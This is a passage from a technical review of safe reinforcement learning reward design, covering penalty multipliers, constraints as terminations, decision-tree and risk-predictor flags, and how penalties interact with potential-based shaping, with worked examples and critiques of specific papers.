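λQ_safe · r  for r < 0

where λ is a positive weight. If the next state is unsafe, a fixed −C replaces the result.

When the reward is negative and the estimated risk is 0, the method multiplies the reward by 0, so a safe action that should receive −1 receives 0. The positive and negative cases combine into a single expression, max(r, 0) − λQ_safe|r|. The method first replaces negative rewards with 0, then subtracts a penalty proportional to the risk and to the size of the original reward. Unlike the α rule, it applies the same penalty to positive and negative rewards of the same size. But it also removes ordinary penalties, such as those for time or energy, from safe behaviour. In the two-route problem with a penalty of 1 per step, the long route's return rises from 3.851 to 6.561 if its estimated risk is 0. This favours safety here, but in another task it could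 leave the agent with little incentive to finish quickly.

Honari and colleagues derive a condition on λ under which every safe action beats every unsafe one, provided that violations do not depend on chance. This guarantee still depends largely on a sufficiently large fixed penalty, −C, where the value of C comes from the bound that Thomas and colleagues proved. With rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and failures that arrive within 10 steps, raising λ makes the condition harder to meet. In the worst case that the proof allows for, a larger λ restores the negative rewards of safe actions for ever, but reduces the positive rewards of unsafe ones for at most 10 steps.

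The experiments compared the multiplier method with six others on seven simulated robot tasks, including running under a speed limit, circling inside a boundary and handling an egg without crushing it. On two tasks, it had higher returns and fewer failures than the others. On three, it failed much less often with comparable returns, and on the remaining two it had higher returns and was nearly the safest. One of the other methods used the charge −C with no multiplier, so the comparison is some evidence that the multiplier helps. However, the best setting varied between robots, and the researchers tuned it separately for each task.

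Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, let the multiplier itself become negative. They add the cost so far in the episode to the critic's estimate of the cost to come, and call an action unsafe if the total x exceeds a limit d. The reward is then multiplied by

f(x) = [bᵈ / (bᵈ − 1)] · [1 − bˣ⁻ᵈ]

where b is a constant above 1. The weight is 1 at zero cost, 0 at the limit and negative beyond it. With their settings, b = 3 and d = 25, it behaves like a switch:

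| Expected total cost x | Weight f(x) | A reward of +1 becomes | A reward of −1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 20 | 0.996 | 0.996 | −0.996 |
| 24 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 26 | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| 28 | −26 | −26 | +26 |

The last column shows a serious problem for any task with negative rewards. Beyond the limit, the weight is negative, so multiplying it by a negative reward gives a positive one. The agent then earns more for a bad action the further it is over the limit. Zhang and Guo describe the weight as a penalty on positive rewards and give no separate rule for negative ones. Checking the sign of the rewards before applying the formula would catch this problem.

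The weight also stays close to 1 until the expected cost is within a few units of the limit, so the agent has little reason to be safer than the limit requires. In line with this, the method kept the average cost close to the limit of 25 per episode on six Safety Gym navigation tasks, with three training runs on each. It earned more reward than the two rival methods that also roughly respected the limit. Ordinary PPO and another safe-learning method, CPO, sometimes earned more but went far over the limit. To help the agent explore, Zhang and Guo start with a limit of 50 and lower it to 25 over the first 50 rounds of training, which allows more violations early on.

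### Scaling everything that comes later

Multiplication can keep rewards positive, which is part of its appeal. Early in training, a walking robot breaks many limits at the same time. If each violation subtracts from the reward, ending the episode by falling over immediately can become the best choice, as it could in Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum task. If violations only shrink a reward that is never negative, carrying on is never worse than stopping.

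*CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to train a four-legged robot. After a violation, it multiplies the current reward and all future rewards by 1 − δ, with δ between 0 and 1. This has the same effect on the expected return as ending the episode with probability δ, though the simulation itself continues. The method is therefore called "constraints as terminations".

In the two-route problem, a flag with termination probability δ lowers the short route's return to 9(1 − δ), so the long route is better when δ exceeds 0.19. The method works even though the flagged step itself has a reward of 0, because it scales down the rewards that come afterwards. This is equivalent to subtracting δ times the return the agent could still have received. The penalty therefore grows automatically when more reward remains, but it shrinks to almost nothing near the end of an episode,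 when little remains.

The effect of shrinking the future return also depends on the zero point of the reward, as the α rule does. If the future return is negative, shrinking it towards zero benefits the agent. Chane-Sane and colleagues therefore assume that rewards are never negative. A designer can ensure this by adding a constant to every reward, but the constant also changes the strength of the penalty. Adding 1 to every reward in the two-route problem lowers the required δ from 0.19 to about 0.016, mainly because the longer route collects the added 1 more times.

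The value of δ depends on how badly the robot violates each constraint. For each one, the algorithm divides the size of the violation by a running average of the largest recent violations, then multiplies the result by a maximum probability. δ is the largest of these values. The maximum probability is 1 for collisions of the robot's body or knees and for excessive foot forces. For the other constraints, such as limits on joint speed, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. Repeated violations compound, so ten steps in a row at δ = 0.25 leave only about 6% of the later reward. The printed algorithm correctly multiplies rewards by 1 − δ, but one sentence in the text says they are multiplied by δ, which would reward the robot only for violations.

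The gradual scale was essential. On flat ground in simulation, the method earned an average reward of 683 and exceeded the joint torque limit 0.5% of the time, while an existing constrained-learning method earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. Two versions that used the full termination probability for every constraint earned 0. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot always breaks some limit, so under the stricter rule it never receives a reward that could teach it to walk.

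They tested the trained policies on the real robot, over stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. The robot succeeded in 79% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. When they also expressed the walking task as a constraint, success rose to 91% but violations rose to 1.7%, so the trade-off between performance and safety remained.

### Letting a safety score gate a task score

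Multiplication also suits designers who want the task reward to count only if the agent earned it safely. A high task score then cannot make up for a safety score of zero, as it could in a sum.

The reward for simulated driving in *CaRL* (2025) works this way:

reward = route progress × product of penalty factors − T

Progress is the share of the route that the car completed in the current step. The factors reduce progress by multiplying it, so they have no effect when it is zero. Multiplication alone would give a crash that stops the car the same reward, zero, as waiting at a junction. The designers therefore end the episode after six kinds of infraction, including collisions, leaving the road and running a red light or stop sign. They also subtract a terminal penalty T of 1 for collisions and red lights. For the other four kinds, T is 0, so the car loses only the progress it could still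 have made, which is small near the end of the route, as with the walking robot.

OpenAI used a simpler product to train language models to handle risky requests. Earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending largely on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, instead score the model's answer. A trained model gives it a safety score s, from 0 for a severe violation of the content policy to 1 for full compliance, and a helpfulness score h, also from 0 to 1. The reward is

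r = h · s

Multiplying helpfulness (h) by safety (s) gives a bare refusal with h = 0 no reward, the same as a dangerous answer with s = 0. A refusal that includes an explanation and safe alternatives can still earn a reward, because it can count as helpful, just as doing what the user asked can. Adding the scores would give a reward of 1 to a helpful but dangerous answer (h = 1, s = 0), a safe but useless one (h = 0, s = 1), and an answer scoring 0.5 on both. Multiplying them gives the last answer 0.25 and the other two nothing.

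This is the α rule with s in place of α. Since hs = h − h(1 − s), multiplying by s is the same as subtracting a penalty of h(1 − s). The penalty for an unsafe answer therefore grows with its helpfulness, so the most useful dangerous instructions lose the most. This setting avoids two weaknesses of the α rule, because the scores are never negative and the reward covers the whole answer, so no later reward is left unmultiplied.

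The product still allows trade-offs between helpfulness and safety. A fully helpful answer with a borderline safety score of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.8, so a perfectly safe answer scores higher only if its helpfulness is above 0.8. Yuan and colleagues say they aim to maximise helpfulness while strictly following the safety policy, but the formula alone does not enforce that. Raising the safety score s to the fourth power, following Mhamed and Gu, would cut the borderline answer's reward to 0.41.

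Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared two otherwise similar models, one trained to refuse and one trained with the new method. The new method made answers safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear. Overall safety was similar on benign and malicious prompts. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4, mostly because the model offered alternatives instead of a flat refusal. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

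The remaining failures also tended to be less serious. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of the unsafe answers from GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained with the new method, carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for the older o3, which learned to refuse. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence. But in that comparison, the new method changed both the reward and the example answers used in an earlier stage of training, so we can't attribute the improvement to multiplication alone.

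## How are undesirable actions flagged, and what has the decision-tree method achieved?

The calculations so far assumed that the flag already exists, but in practice someone has to build it. The methods differ mainly in how much the engineer has to know in advance. An engineer can write a rule, which needs an exact description of the bad behaviour. People can also label recorded actions as good or bad, which only requires them to recognise bad behaviour when they see it, and a classifier can then extend those labels to new cases. A predictor can estimate how likely an action is to end in harm later, and it can learn this from a record of past accidents.

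### Rules written by hand

The simplest rule is to flag an action if the next state lies outside a known safe region. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this rule for two of its comparison agents, with a penalty of 1 for one and 1,000 for the other.

Many unwanted behaviours are patterns over time, so a test on a single state cannot detect them. *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues, 2022) describes these patterns with *scenarios*, small programs that follow the agent's actions during training. A scenario can mark an action as "blocked" at a given moment. The agent can still take the action, but its reward R becomes αR − Δ, where α is a scaling factor and Δ is a penalty.

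They tested the idea on Aurora, a program that controls how fast a computer sends data. A sender that keeps raising its rate can crowd out others on the same link, so their one scenario was meant to block a third consecutive increase. They set α to 0, which replaced the reward for a blocked action with −4.5. The paper gives Δ as −4.5, but its formula would then give a reward of +4.5. Penalties below 2 had too little effect, and penalties of 10 or more stopped the agent from learning its main task.

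The penalty reduced the share of steps in which Aurora broke the rule from 9–11% to about 0.34%, with a similar final reward. However, the penalised agent needed about 40,000 training epochs to reach a good policy, compared with 3,000 for the original. Yerushalmi and colleagues attribute the delay to the extra constraint it had to learn. Another possible cause is that Aurora's inputs describe recent network conditions and don't directly include how many times it has just raised the rate, so the agent may have had too little information to predict when the next increase would bring a penalty.

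The rule is short, but its printed code seems to mistakenly penalise the fourth increase in a row instead of the third, because it counts three increases before it starts blocking. The experiment counted violations of the rule but didn't measure how much bandwidth other senders received, so we don't know how much fairer the agent became. *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Scenario-Based Modeling*, a peer-reviewed journal article by Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues, later presented the same general technique.

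Written rules have the advantage that software can sometimes prove whether a trained network obeys them. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022) trained a small wheeled robot to reach a target without a map. They wrote three rules, called scenarios, that forbade turning back and forth on the spot, turning more than 180 degrees, and turning when the way to the target was clear. Their method treats violations as a separate penalty and adjusts its weight during training. Ordinary agents broke the three rules about 13, 3 and 17 times per episode, respectively, and reached the target 87% of the time. Agents trained with the rules almost never broke them and reached the target about 95% of the time.

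Corsi and colleagues then used a verification program to search for any input that would make a network break a rule. They checked 60 networks of each kind, all with a success rate of at least 85%.

| Rule | Ordinary networks that can break it | Networks trained with the rules that can break it | Trained with the rules and proved to obey | Trained with the rules, no answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
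| No turning back and forth | 60 | 22 | 38 | 0 |
| No turn over 180 degrees | 51 | 0 | 41 | 19 |
| No turning when the way is clear | 60 | 9 | 34 | 17 |

Violations had almost disappeared in simulation, yet more than a third of the networks trained with the rules could still make the robot turn back and forth on some input. Those inputs may be rare, or may never occur on a real robot, but checking whether any exist is a much more demanding test than counting violations in test runs.

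The paper also compares this method with the earlier fixed penalties and reports higher success and fewer violations. But it used a penalty of 1.0 to compare success rates and 0.05 to compare violations. A large penalty can hurt the task and a small one can leave violations in place, so these results don't rule out a value in between that does well on both. Corsi and colleagues make a stronger practical argument that every new rule may force the designer to retune the fixed penalties. *Enforcing Specific Behaviours via Constrained DRL and Scenario-Based Programming*, a peer-reviewed paper by Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues, develops the approach further.

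Written rules also work for language models that act through software tools. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) check each action against the state just before it and penalise violations such as destructive file deletion. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent solves by typing commands into a computer. The penalty cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, while productive commands rose from about 4 to about 13. Task success was 10% with the penalty and 12% without, a difference well within the variation between runs. Because success was so low, these results are weak evidence of how much task success a more capable agent would lose.

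Li and Shi report high success with almost no violations on simpler administration and customer-service tasks. Their full method also rewards the compliant action and starts from a few scripted demonstrations, and the penalty was unreliable without these additions. They advise designers to flag specific bad actions and never lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive moves by doing nothing. Li works at Pine AI, which has a commercial interest in such agents.

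### Learning the flag from labelled examples

Carmel and Katz argue that engineers often can't write a rule that identifies undesirable actions, because someone may see that an action is wrong without being able to say exactly why. Their method therefore starts from examples. They record a trained agent, and a human expert marks state-action pairs as desirable or undesirable.

The engineer then chooses a *grammar*, a set of functions that turn the agent's raw inputs into features a decision tree can test. Aurora's grammar takes the last ten sending ratios, which compare packets sent with packets received. It adds their differences, the signs of those differences, short averages and the chosen action, for a total of 70 features. The traffic-light controller has 80 yes-or-no inputs, one for each of the ten segments in each of eight lanes. Its grammar includes the average occupancy of the segments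 nearest the junction. In Snake, the useful features compare directions, for example by testing whether the snake is already facing the apple.

Standard software fits a tree to the labelled pairs, and the engineer reads the tree to see what rules it has learned. In Aurora's tree, raising the rate is always desirable, while lowering it is undesirable if recent sending ratios are below about 1.2. The engineer can change that boundary if it seems wrong. A suitable grammar makes the tree easier to read and change. With Snake's grammar, the traffic tree needed 20 levels of questions instead of 10 and was slightly less accurate.

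The last step is to retrain the agent several times, using the tree to flag undesirable actions and a different value of the reward modifier α each time, and to keep the version with the highest reward.

### The three case studies

Carmel and Katz applied the method to Aurora, the traffic lights and Snake. The table gives accuracy as a plain percentage for Aurora. For the other two, it gives *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on desirable pairs and the accuracy on undesirable pairs.

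| | Aurora | Traffic lights | Snake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged behaviour | Lowering the sending rate when network conditions are nearly perfect | Giving green to empty lanes while others are jammed | Turning away from the apple with no obstacle nearby |
| Undesirable pairs labelled | 11,000 | 14,000 | 3,500 |
| Desirable pairs labelled | 11,000 | 82,000 | 18,000 |
| Accuracy of the tree | Over 99.5% | Over 99% | 99.92% |
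| Values of α, besides 1 | Eight, from 0.8 down to 0.01 | Four, from 0.75 down to 0.1 | Four, from 0.75 down to 0.1 |
| Agents trained per value | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Fall in undesirable behaviour | About 60% | 89.4% | 93% |
| Extra training time | Up to 38% | 11% per episode | About 1% |
| Effect on reward | Generally higher | Higher | About 1.5% lower |

The reductions are relative to agents trained with α = 1, which leaves the reward unchanged. In all three studies, agents trained with smaller values of α showed less of the undesirable behaviour. The effect was weakest in Aurora, where about 40% of the undesirable behaviour remained. Carmel and Katz suggest that this was because the original agent behaved that way so often.

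The extra training time comes partly from running the tree at every step, and the researchers expect better code to reduce it. For the traffic lights, the 11% doesn't include all the extra training, because agents with a low α also needed roughly 30 to 40 more training iterations to settle, a large addition when each model had 100.

### How strong is the evidence?

The falls of 89.4% and 93% are large, and the method worked with three very different agents. But Carmel and Katz don't state who or what judged the retrained agents. In the Aurora study alone, 45 agents with 1,500 test steps each would produce 67,500 actions, so a program probably judged them. If that program was the decision tree, the results show that the agents learned to avoid the tree's flags, which is weaker evidence than showing that they behave better. If the program applied a separate rule, the engineers could have used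 that rule as the flag. Carmel and Katz leave a double-blind trial, in which people would classify behaviour and interpret the tree, to future work.

The labels raise a similar doubt, because the method is meant for behaviour that engineers can't specify, yet the paper states a criterion for each case. For Aurora, the researchers looked for very low latency (delay) and all ten sending ratios below 1.2. The tree found boundaries of 1.195 and 1.2, so it mostly recovered what they had put in. This shows that a tree can learn a clear rule from examples, but not that it can learn a vague human judgement. A comparison with agents penalised by the written criterion would have shown whether learning the flag added anything.

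The Aurora tree also leaves out latency, which is part of that criterion. Its features describe only sending ratios and the agent's action. This didn't matter much on the recorded data, where the tree was over 99.5% accurate. But if a retrained agent meets rising latency before any packets are lost, lowering the rate could be sensible, and the tree may still flag it.

Snake is an easy test for a different reason. By a rough count, its inputs allow 4 snake directions, 8 apple directions and 16 combinations of obstacles. With 4 possible actions, that makes at most 2,048 different state-action pairs. The researchers had about 21,500 labelled examples, so the tree could have learned many of its answers by seeing the same pairs repeatedly.

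Like the traffic controller's flagged action, Aurora's also hurts the task itself, because lowering the rate on a clear network wastes capacity. Neither study tests whether a penalty can overcome a real conflict between reward and safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) includes a task with such a conflict. An obstacle always stands between the agent and its goal, so the actions that best serve the task are usually unsafe. Training on this task settled best with a low penalty factor, whereas a simulated quadrotor needed higher ones, so experience from one kind of task may not apply to another.

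The advice to keep the agent with the highest reward also assumes that safer agents earn more reward. In the two-route problem, when each step subtracts 1 from the reward, the agent takes the safe route only if α is below about 0.235. The safe agent earns 3.851, while an agent trained with a larger α takes the flagged route and earns 7.1 before the penalty, so choosing by reward would pick the unsafe agent. When safety and reward conflict, the engineer needs to set an acceptable rate of undesirable behaviour first and compare rewards only among the agents that meet it.

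Each setting had only three to five training runs, which matters little for falls of 90% but makes small differences in reward uncertain. In the main Snake experiment, the method lowered the average reward by about 1.5%. In a later comparison with α = 0.1, the retrained agents scored slightly higher than the original ones. The method therefore seems to have had no clear effect on Snake's reward.

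That later comparison was with VIPER, Bastani and colleagues' method for copying a trained network's policy into a decision tree, so that engineers can verify the tree instead of the network. Carmel and Katz use their tree only to judge the agent's actions, whereas VIPER uses its tree to choose them. In 100 runs on the traffic lights, the retrained agent behaved undesirably least often, followed by VIPER and then the original agent. The order was the same in Snake, but all three earned similar rewards.

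The paper is inconsistent about VIPER's reward in the traffic task. In the detailed results, VIPER's reward is equal to or slightly higher than the retrained agent's, but according to the summary, the retrained agent earned higher rewards in both tasks. Carmel and Katz also count their smaller trees as an advantage (511 nodes against 3,139 for traffic, and 211 against 241 for Snake). However, the comparison is uneven because VIPER's tree has to describe a whole policy, while theirs describes only one kind of mistake. VIPER was also not designed to reduce undesirable behaviour, so it is a weak baseline on that measure.

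These experiments are good evidence that a decision tree can turn clear examples into a usable flag and that agents respond to it, but weak evidence about behaviour that people can't define or that earns high reward. The abstract of the conference version, Carmel and Katz's *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Software* (2024), makes the same broad claims.

### Why an accurate classifier can raise many false flags

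The share of a decision tree's flags that are correct depends on how common the undesirable behaviour is, even when the tree is 99.5% accurate. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps, of which 1% are undesirable, and the tree is right 99.5% of the time on both kinds. On average, it flags 99.5 of the 100 undesirable steps and 0.5% of the 9,900 desirable ones, or 49.5, so about a third of all flags (49.5 out of 149) are false.

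| Share of steps that are undesirable | Correct flags per 10,000 steps | False flags per 10,000 steps | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,975 | 25 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 995 | 45 | 4.3% |
| 1% | 99.5 | 49.5 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 9.95 | 49.95 | 83% |

The top row matches the Aurora study, which had equal numbers of desirable and undesirable labelled pairs, so false flags would be hard to notice. As the penalty makes undesirable behaviour rarer, a larger share of the flags mark good behaviour by mistake. In the traffic data, about 15% of the labelled pairs were undesirable. If the original agent made the mistake at the same rate, a fall of 89.4% would leave a rate of about 1.5%. With 99% accuracy on both desirable and undesirable pairs, nearly 40% of the flags on the retrained agent would then be false.

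How much harm this does depends on the pattern of the errors. If they were random, a desirable action would lose only 0.005p on average and an undesirable one 0.995p, so the agent could still easily tell them apart. But a decision tree always gives the same answer for the same input, so if it wrongly flags a desirable action once, it does so every time, and the agent learns to avoid that action. In the two-route problem, if the tree flags the first step of both routes, the short route returns 9 − p and the long one 7.29 − p, so the agent takes the short route however large the penalty is.

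Accuracy on a balanced data set is not enough to test a flag. An engineer can also record the retrained agent, have people check a sample of flagged and unflagged steps, and look for good actions that the tree always flags. Checking the retrained agent matters because it may reach states that the original agent rarely visited.

Some rules inevitably flag harmless actions as unsafe. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) describes a method that flags an action if its estimated value, learned from earlier tasks, is below the average for that state. Unless all the values are equal, at least one action is below average, so the method flags an action even when all of them are harmless. This can slow exploration, especially when rewards are rare.

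### Predicting danger before it arrives

Some actions look harmless when the agent takes them and lead to an accident later. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, an earlier paper than their *Safety Modulation*, train a classifier to estimate the probability that a state-action pair leads to an unsafe state. The agent's reward becomes

r − λ · p(unsafe | s, a)

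where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 10, an action with an estimated risk of 20% loses 2. The penalty rises gradually with the risk, unlike the all-or-nothing flag of a decision tree.

The classifier needs no human labels, because the simulator reports when the agent enters an unsafe state. Safe pairs are harder to identify, since an action that caused no accident this time may cause one later. Zhang and Guo therefore use a "contrastive" approach, training the classifier to tell pairs that led to an unsafe state from pairs drawn at random from all experience. If F is the classifier's output, the estimated risk is F/(1 − F). For a pair with a true risk of 0.2, F should be 0.2/1.2, or about 0.167, which the formula converts back to 0.2. They limit F to 0.5 so that the estimate can't exceed 1.

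The conversion works only if training weights unsafe examples by how often they occur. Suppose 5% of all pairs lead to an unsafe state, but the classifier sees as many unsafe examples as random ones. Its risk estimates are then 20 times too high, capped at 1. The printed algorithm doesn't specify this weighting. It also stores only the last pair before each violation as an unsafe example, so the classifier may mostly learn to recognise danger one step away.

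Zhang and Guo also derive a lower bound on λ. Suppose an unsafe episode lasts H steps and its risk rises in a straight line from p₀ to 1. The risk passes a chosen threshold η after about T steps, where T is (η − p₀)H/(1 − p₀) rounded down. The bound is

λ > (1 − γ^H)(r_max − r_min) / [ηγ^T(1 − γ^(H−T))]

The numerator comes from the largest possible difference in task reward over H steps, and the denominator from the penalty of at least λη that the agent receives on each step after T. The proof omits all earlier penalties, so the bound is larger than necessary. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, H = 100, p₀ = 0 and η = 0.9, λ must be above about 18.2. Counting the penalties on all 100 steps lowers this threshold to about 2.4.

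The straight-line assumption is also hard to justify. A walking robot may be stable until it trips, in which case the risk jumps near the end and the agent's total penalty is much smaller than the proof assumes. The proof also assumes that safe behaviour has a predicted risk of zero. With λ = 18.2, wrongly predicting a 1% risk for safe behaviour adds a penalty of 0.18 per step, a large share of a reward that is at most 1.

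The bound doesn't match the training procedure very well either. To avoid accidents, the algorithm ends an episode as soon as the predicted risk passes η, which was 0.9 in the experiments. The agent therefore never takes the high-risk steps whose penalties the proof relies on. It may still learn to avoid danger, because it receives smaller penalties before the episode ends and loses the rewards it could have earned later.

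Zhang and Guo tested the method on the same four simulated robots as Thomas and colleagues, with three million-step runs per method on each robot. The risk classifier did slightly worse than the algorithm of Thomas and colleagues on two robots and better on the other two, without needing a learned model of the environment. It earned much higher returns with far fewer violations than two methods that adjust a penalty during training. The experiments always combined the risk penalty with ending episodes early, so they can't show how much either contributed.

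More recent methods use similar predictions in other ways. *Bresa* (2025) describes a robot controller that leaves the reward unchanged and switches to a separate recovery policy when the predicted risk of an action is too high. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) trains a classifier of unsafe pairs. A program labels the pairs by comparing an estimated feasibility score with a threshold. The classifier also trains on slightly altered copies of the recorded pairs, which keep the original labels. Automatic labelling makes large data sets easier to build, but any error in the score carries over to the classifier, and a copy of a pair close to the threshold may have the wrong label.

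## Can a penalty be added to another reward-shaping method without changing either?

Carmel and Katz say their method can combine with any reward-reshaping technique as a black box, and they are right as far as the code is concerned. But whether the penalty and the shaping both still work as intended depends on the kind of shaping and the order in which the program applies them.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

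Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one kind of shaping never changes which policies are optimal. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which usually expresses how promising the state looks. Each step then adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward, where s is the state the agent leaves and s′ the state it enters.

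In the two-route problem, suppose the state after the flagged step has a potential of 5, and the start and the goal have 0. Shaping adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward for the flagged step and subtracts 5 from the reward for the step to the goal. The short route returns 4.5 + 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 9, the same as without shaping, because the later loss is discounted to 4.5 and cancels the earlier gain.

The proof is the same cancellation over any number of steps. For a path through states s₀, s₁, … up to s_T, the discounted shaping terms add up to

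[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential appears twice with opposite signs, so these terms cancel. The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because it starts in s₀. If γᵀΦ(s_T) is zero, every policy's return therefore falls by Φ(s₀), and their ranking doesn't change. The same holds from any starting state, so in each state s the Q-values of all actions fall by Φ(s). The short route still beats the long one by 1.71, and the threshold penalty is still 1.71.

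Cancellation also stops an agent from gaining extra reward by going in circles. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a well-known case in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal received extra reward for making progress, and learned to circle instead of arriving. Under a potential, some steps of a loop can still earn positive shaping reward, but no policy can raise its return by looping.

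The guarantee has conditions that shaping code can easily break:

- The potential must be zero in every state that ends an episode. In a task that never ends, it is enough that the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1.
- F must use the same γ as the agent. If the shaping code leaves γ out and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the short route in the example returns 9.5, and the threshold penalty rises to 2.21.
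- Φ must depend only on the state and stay fixed during training, unless the designer uses one of the extensions described below.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains the reason for the first condition, which is that each transition subtracts the potential the previous one added, but no transition remains after the last state to do so. The variant of the two-route problem that subtracts 1 at every step illustrates this. Subtracting 1 per step is the same as giving every state, including the goal, a potential of 10, because 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. The goal's potential is never subtracted, and it is worth more to the agent on the shorter route, which is why the threshold penalty in that variant was 3.249. Setting the goal's potential to 0 changes the shaping on the last step from −1 to −10 and brings the threshold back to 1.71.

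Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of added term is certain to be harmless. Many other terms may still be harmless in a particular task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is also harmless, as *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes. This doesn't apply to the reward modifier α, which multiplies the reward only on flagged steps.

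Researchers sometimes call shaping with such a guarantee "safe". Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) warn in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that "safe" here means the shaping will not harm learning, not that it avoids harm to people or property. If the original reward favours a dangerous policy, "safe" shaping preserves that policy.

### Subtracting a penalty next to potential-based shaping

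The black-box claim holds fully for an additive penalty. Subtracting p and adding F gives r − p + F in either order, so the theorem applies with r − p as the task reward, and the best policies are those for r − p, whatever the potentials are. With p = 2 and a potential of 5 after the flagged step, the reward for that step is 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 and the short route returns 2.5 + 4.5 = 7. The long route returns 7.29, so it is the better route, as it would be without the shaping.

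A penalty can be added to another reward-shaping method without changing either only if neither uses the other's output. Some of the penalties described earlier adjust to the rewards or value estimates seen in training, and shaping changes both. Adding shaping may therefore make these penalties larger or smaller, even if their formulas stay the same.

### A penalty written as a potential

Carmel and Katz's own example combines the methods differently. They suggest adjusting their method to use potential-based shaping by adding a term to the reward instead of multiplying it. If that term is itself potential-based, it replaces the penalty and, by the theorem, cannot change the best policy.

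Suppose a designer gives the state after the flagged step a potential of −1,000. The flagged step loses 900, but the next step gains 1,000, which is worth 900 when discounted to the start. The two cancel whatever the size of the potential, so the short route still returns 9 and the designer cannot forbid the flagged action this way.

A penalty written as a potential can still discourage the unsafe action for a while. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that, given the same experience, a Q-learning agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose Q-values start higher by the state's potential, Φ(s). If both agents choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state, as most do, they also behave identically. A potential of −1,000 is therefore a very pessimistic initial estimate, which experience corrects.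 If each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way to its target, the agent has to visit that state at least 60 times before it rates the flagged route above the long one again. This may prevent some violations early in training, but an agent that keeps exploring will eventually prefer the flagged route.

Guidance of this kind might have been enough for the traffic lights and Aurora, where the flagged actions already lowered the task reward. It would not help against an unsafe action that raises the task reward. An ordinary potential also depends only on the state, so the designer would have to assign it to whatever state the flagged action leads to.

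One exception is a crash that ends the episode. If the crashed state has a potential of −50, no later step cancels the loss. The potential then works as an ordinary penalty, because it breaks the condition that terminal states have zero potential.

### Multiplying before or after shaping

The order does matter for a reward modifier. If the program adds F first and then applies α, it scales the shaping on flagged steps but not the repayment on the next step, so the two no longer cancel. In the two-route problem with α = 0.5, the outcome depends entirely on the potential of the state after the flagged step:

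| Potential after the flagged step | Shaped reward for that step | After applying α | Return of the short route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 6.75 | Long |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.35 | 7.65 | Short, flagged |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | Short, flagged |
| −2 | −1.8 | −3.6 | 7.2 | Long |

The long route returns 7.29 in every row. The flagged step has no task reward, so the whole penalty comes from the shaping. The safe route has the higher return only if the potential is above 3.8 or below −1.9. A designer who adjusts the potentials to speed up learning would unknowingly change the strength of the penalty.

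Better shaping can even remove the penalty. The most informative potential for a state is the best return available from it, which is 9 at the start and 10 after the flagged step. With these potentials, the shaped reward for the flagged step is 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, so multiplying it by α changes nothing. In any deterministic task, potentials equal to the true values make the shaped reward 0 for every action that is best for the task, so the multiplier has no effect on the flagged actions that the agent has the strongest incentive to take.

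Multiplying first and shaping afterwards avoids this interference. The reward is then the modified task reward plus F, the potentials cancel, and the best policy is the one that the α rule would produce alone. In the basic two-route problem that is still the flagged route, so the effect of the order is easier to see when each step also costs 1. With α = 0.2 and a potential of 5 after the flagged step:

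- Multiplying first turns the flagged reward of −1 into −5. The short route then returns 3.1, less than the long route's 3.851, so the agent takes the safe route.
- Shaping first turns −1 into 3.5, which α reduces to 0.7. The short route then returns 0.7 + 0.9 × (9 − 5) = 4.3, so the agent takes the flagged route.

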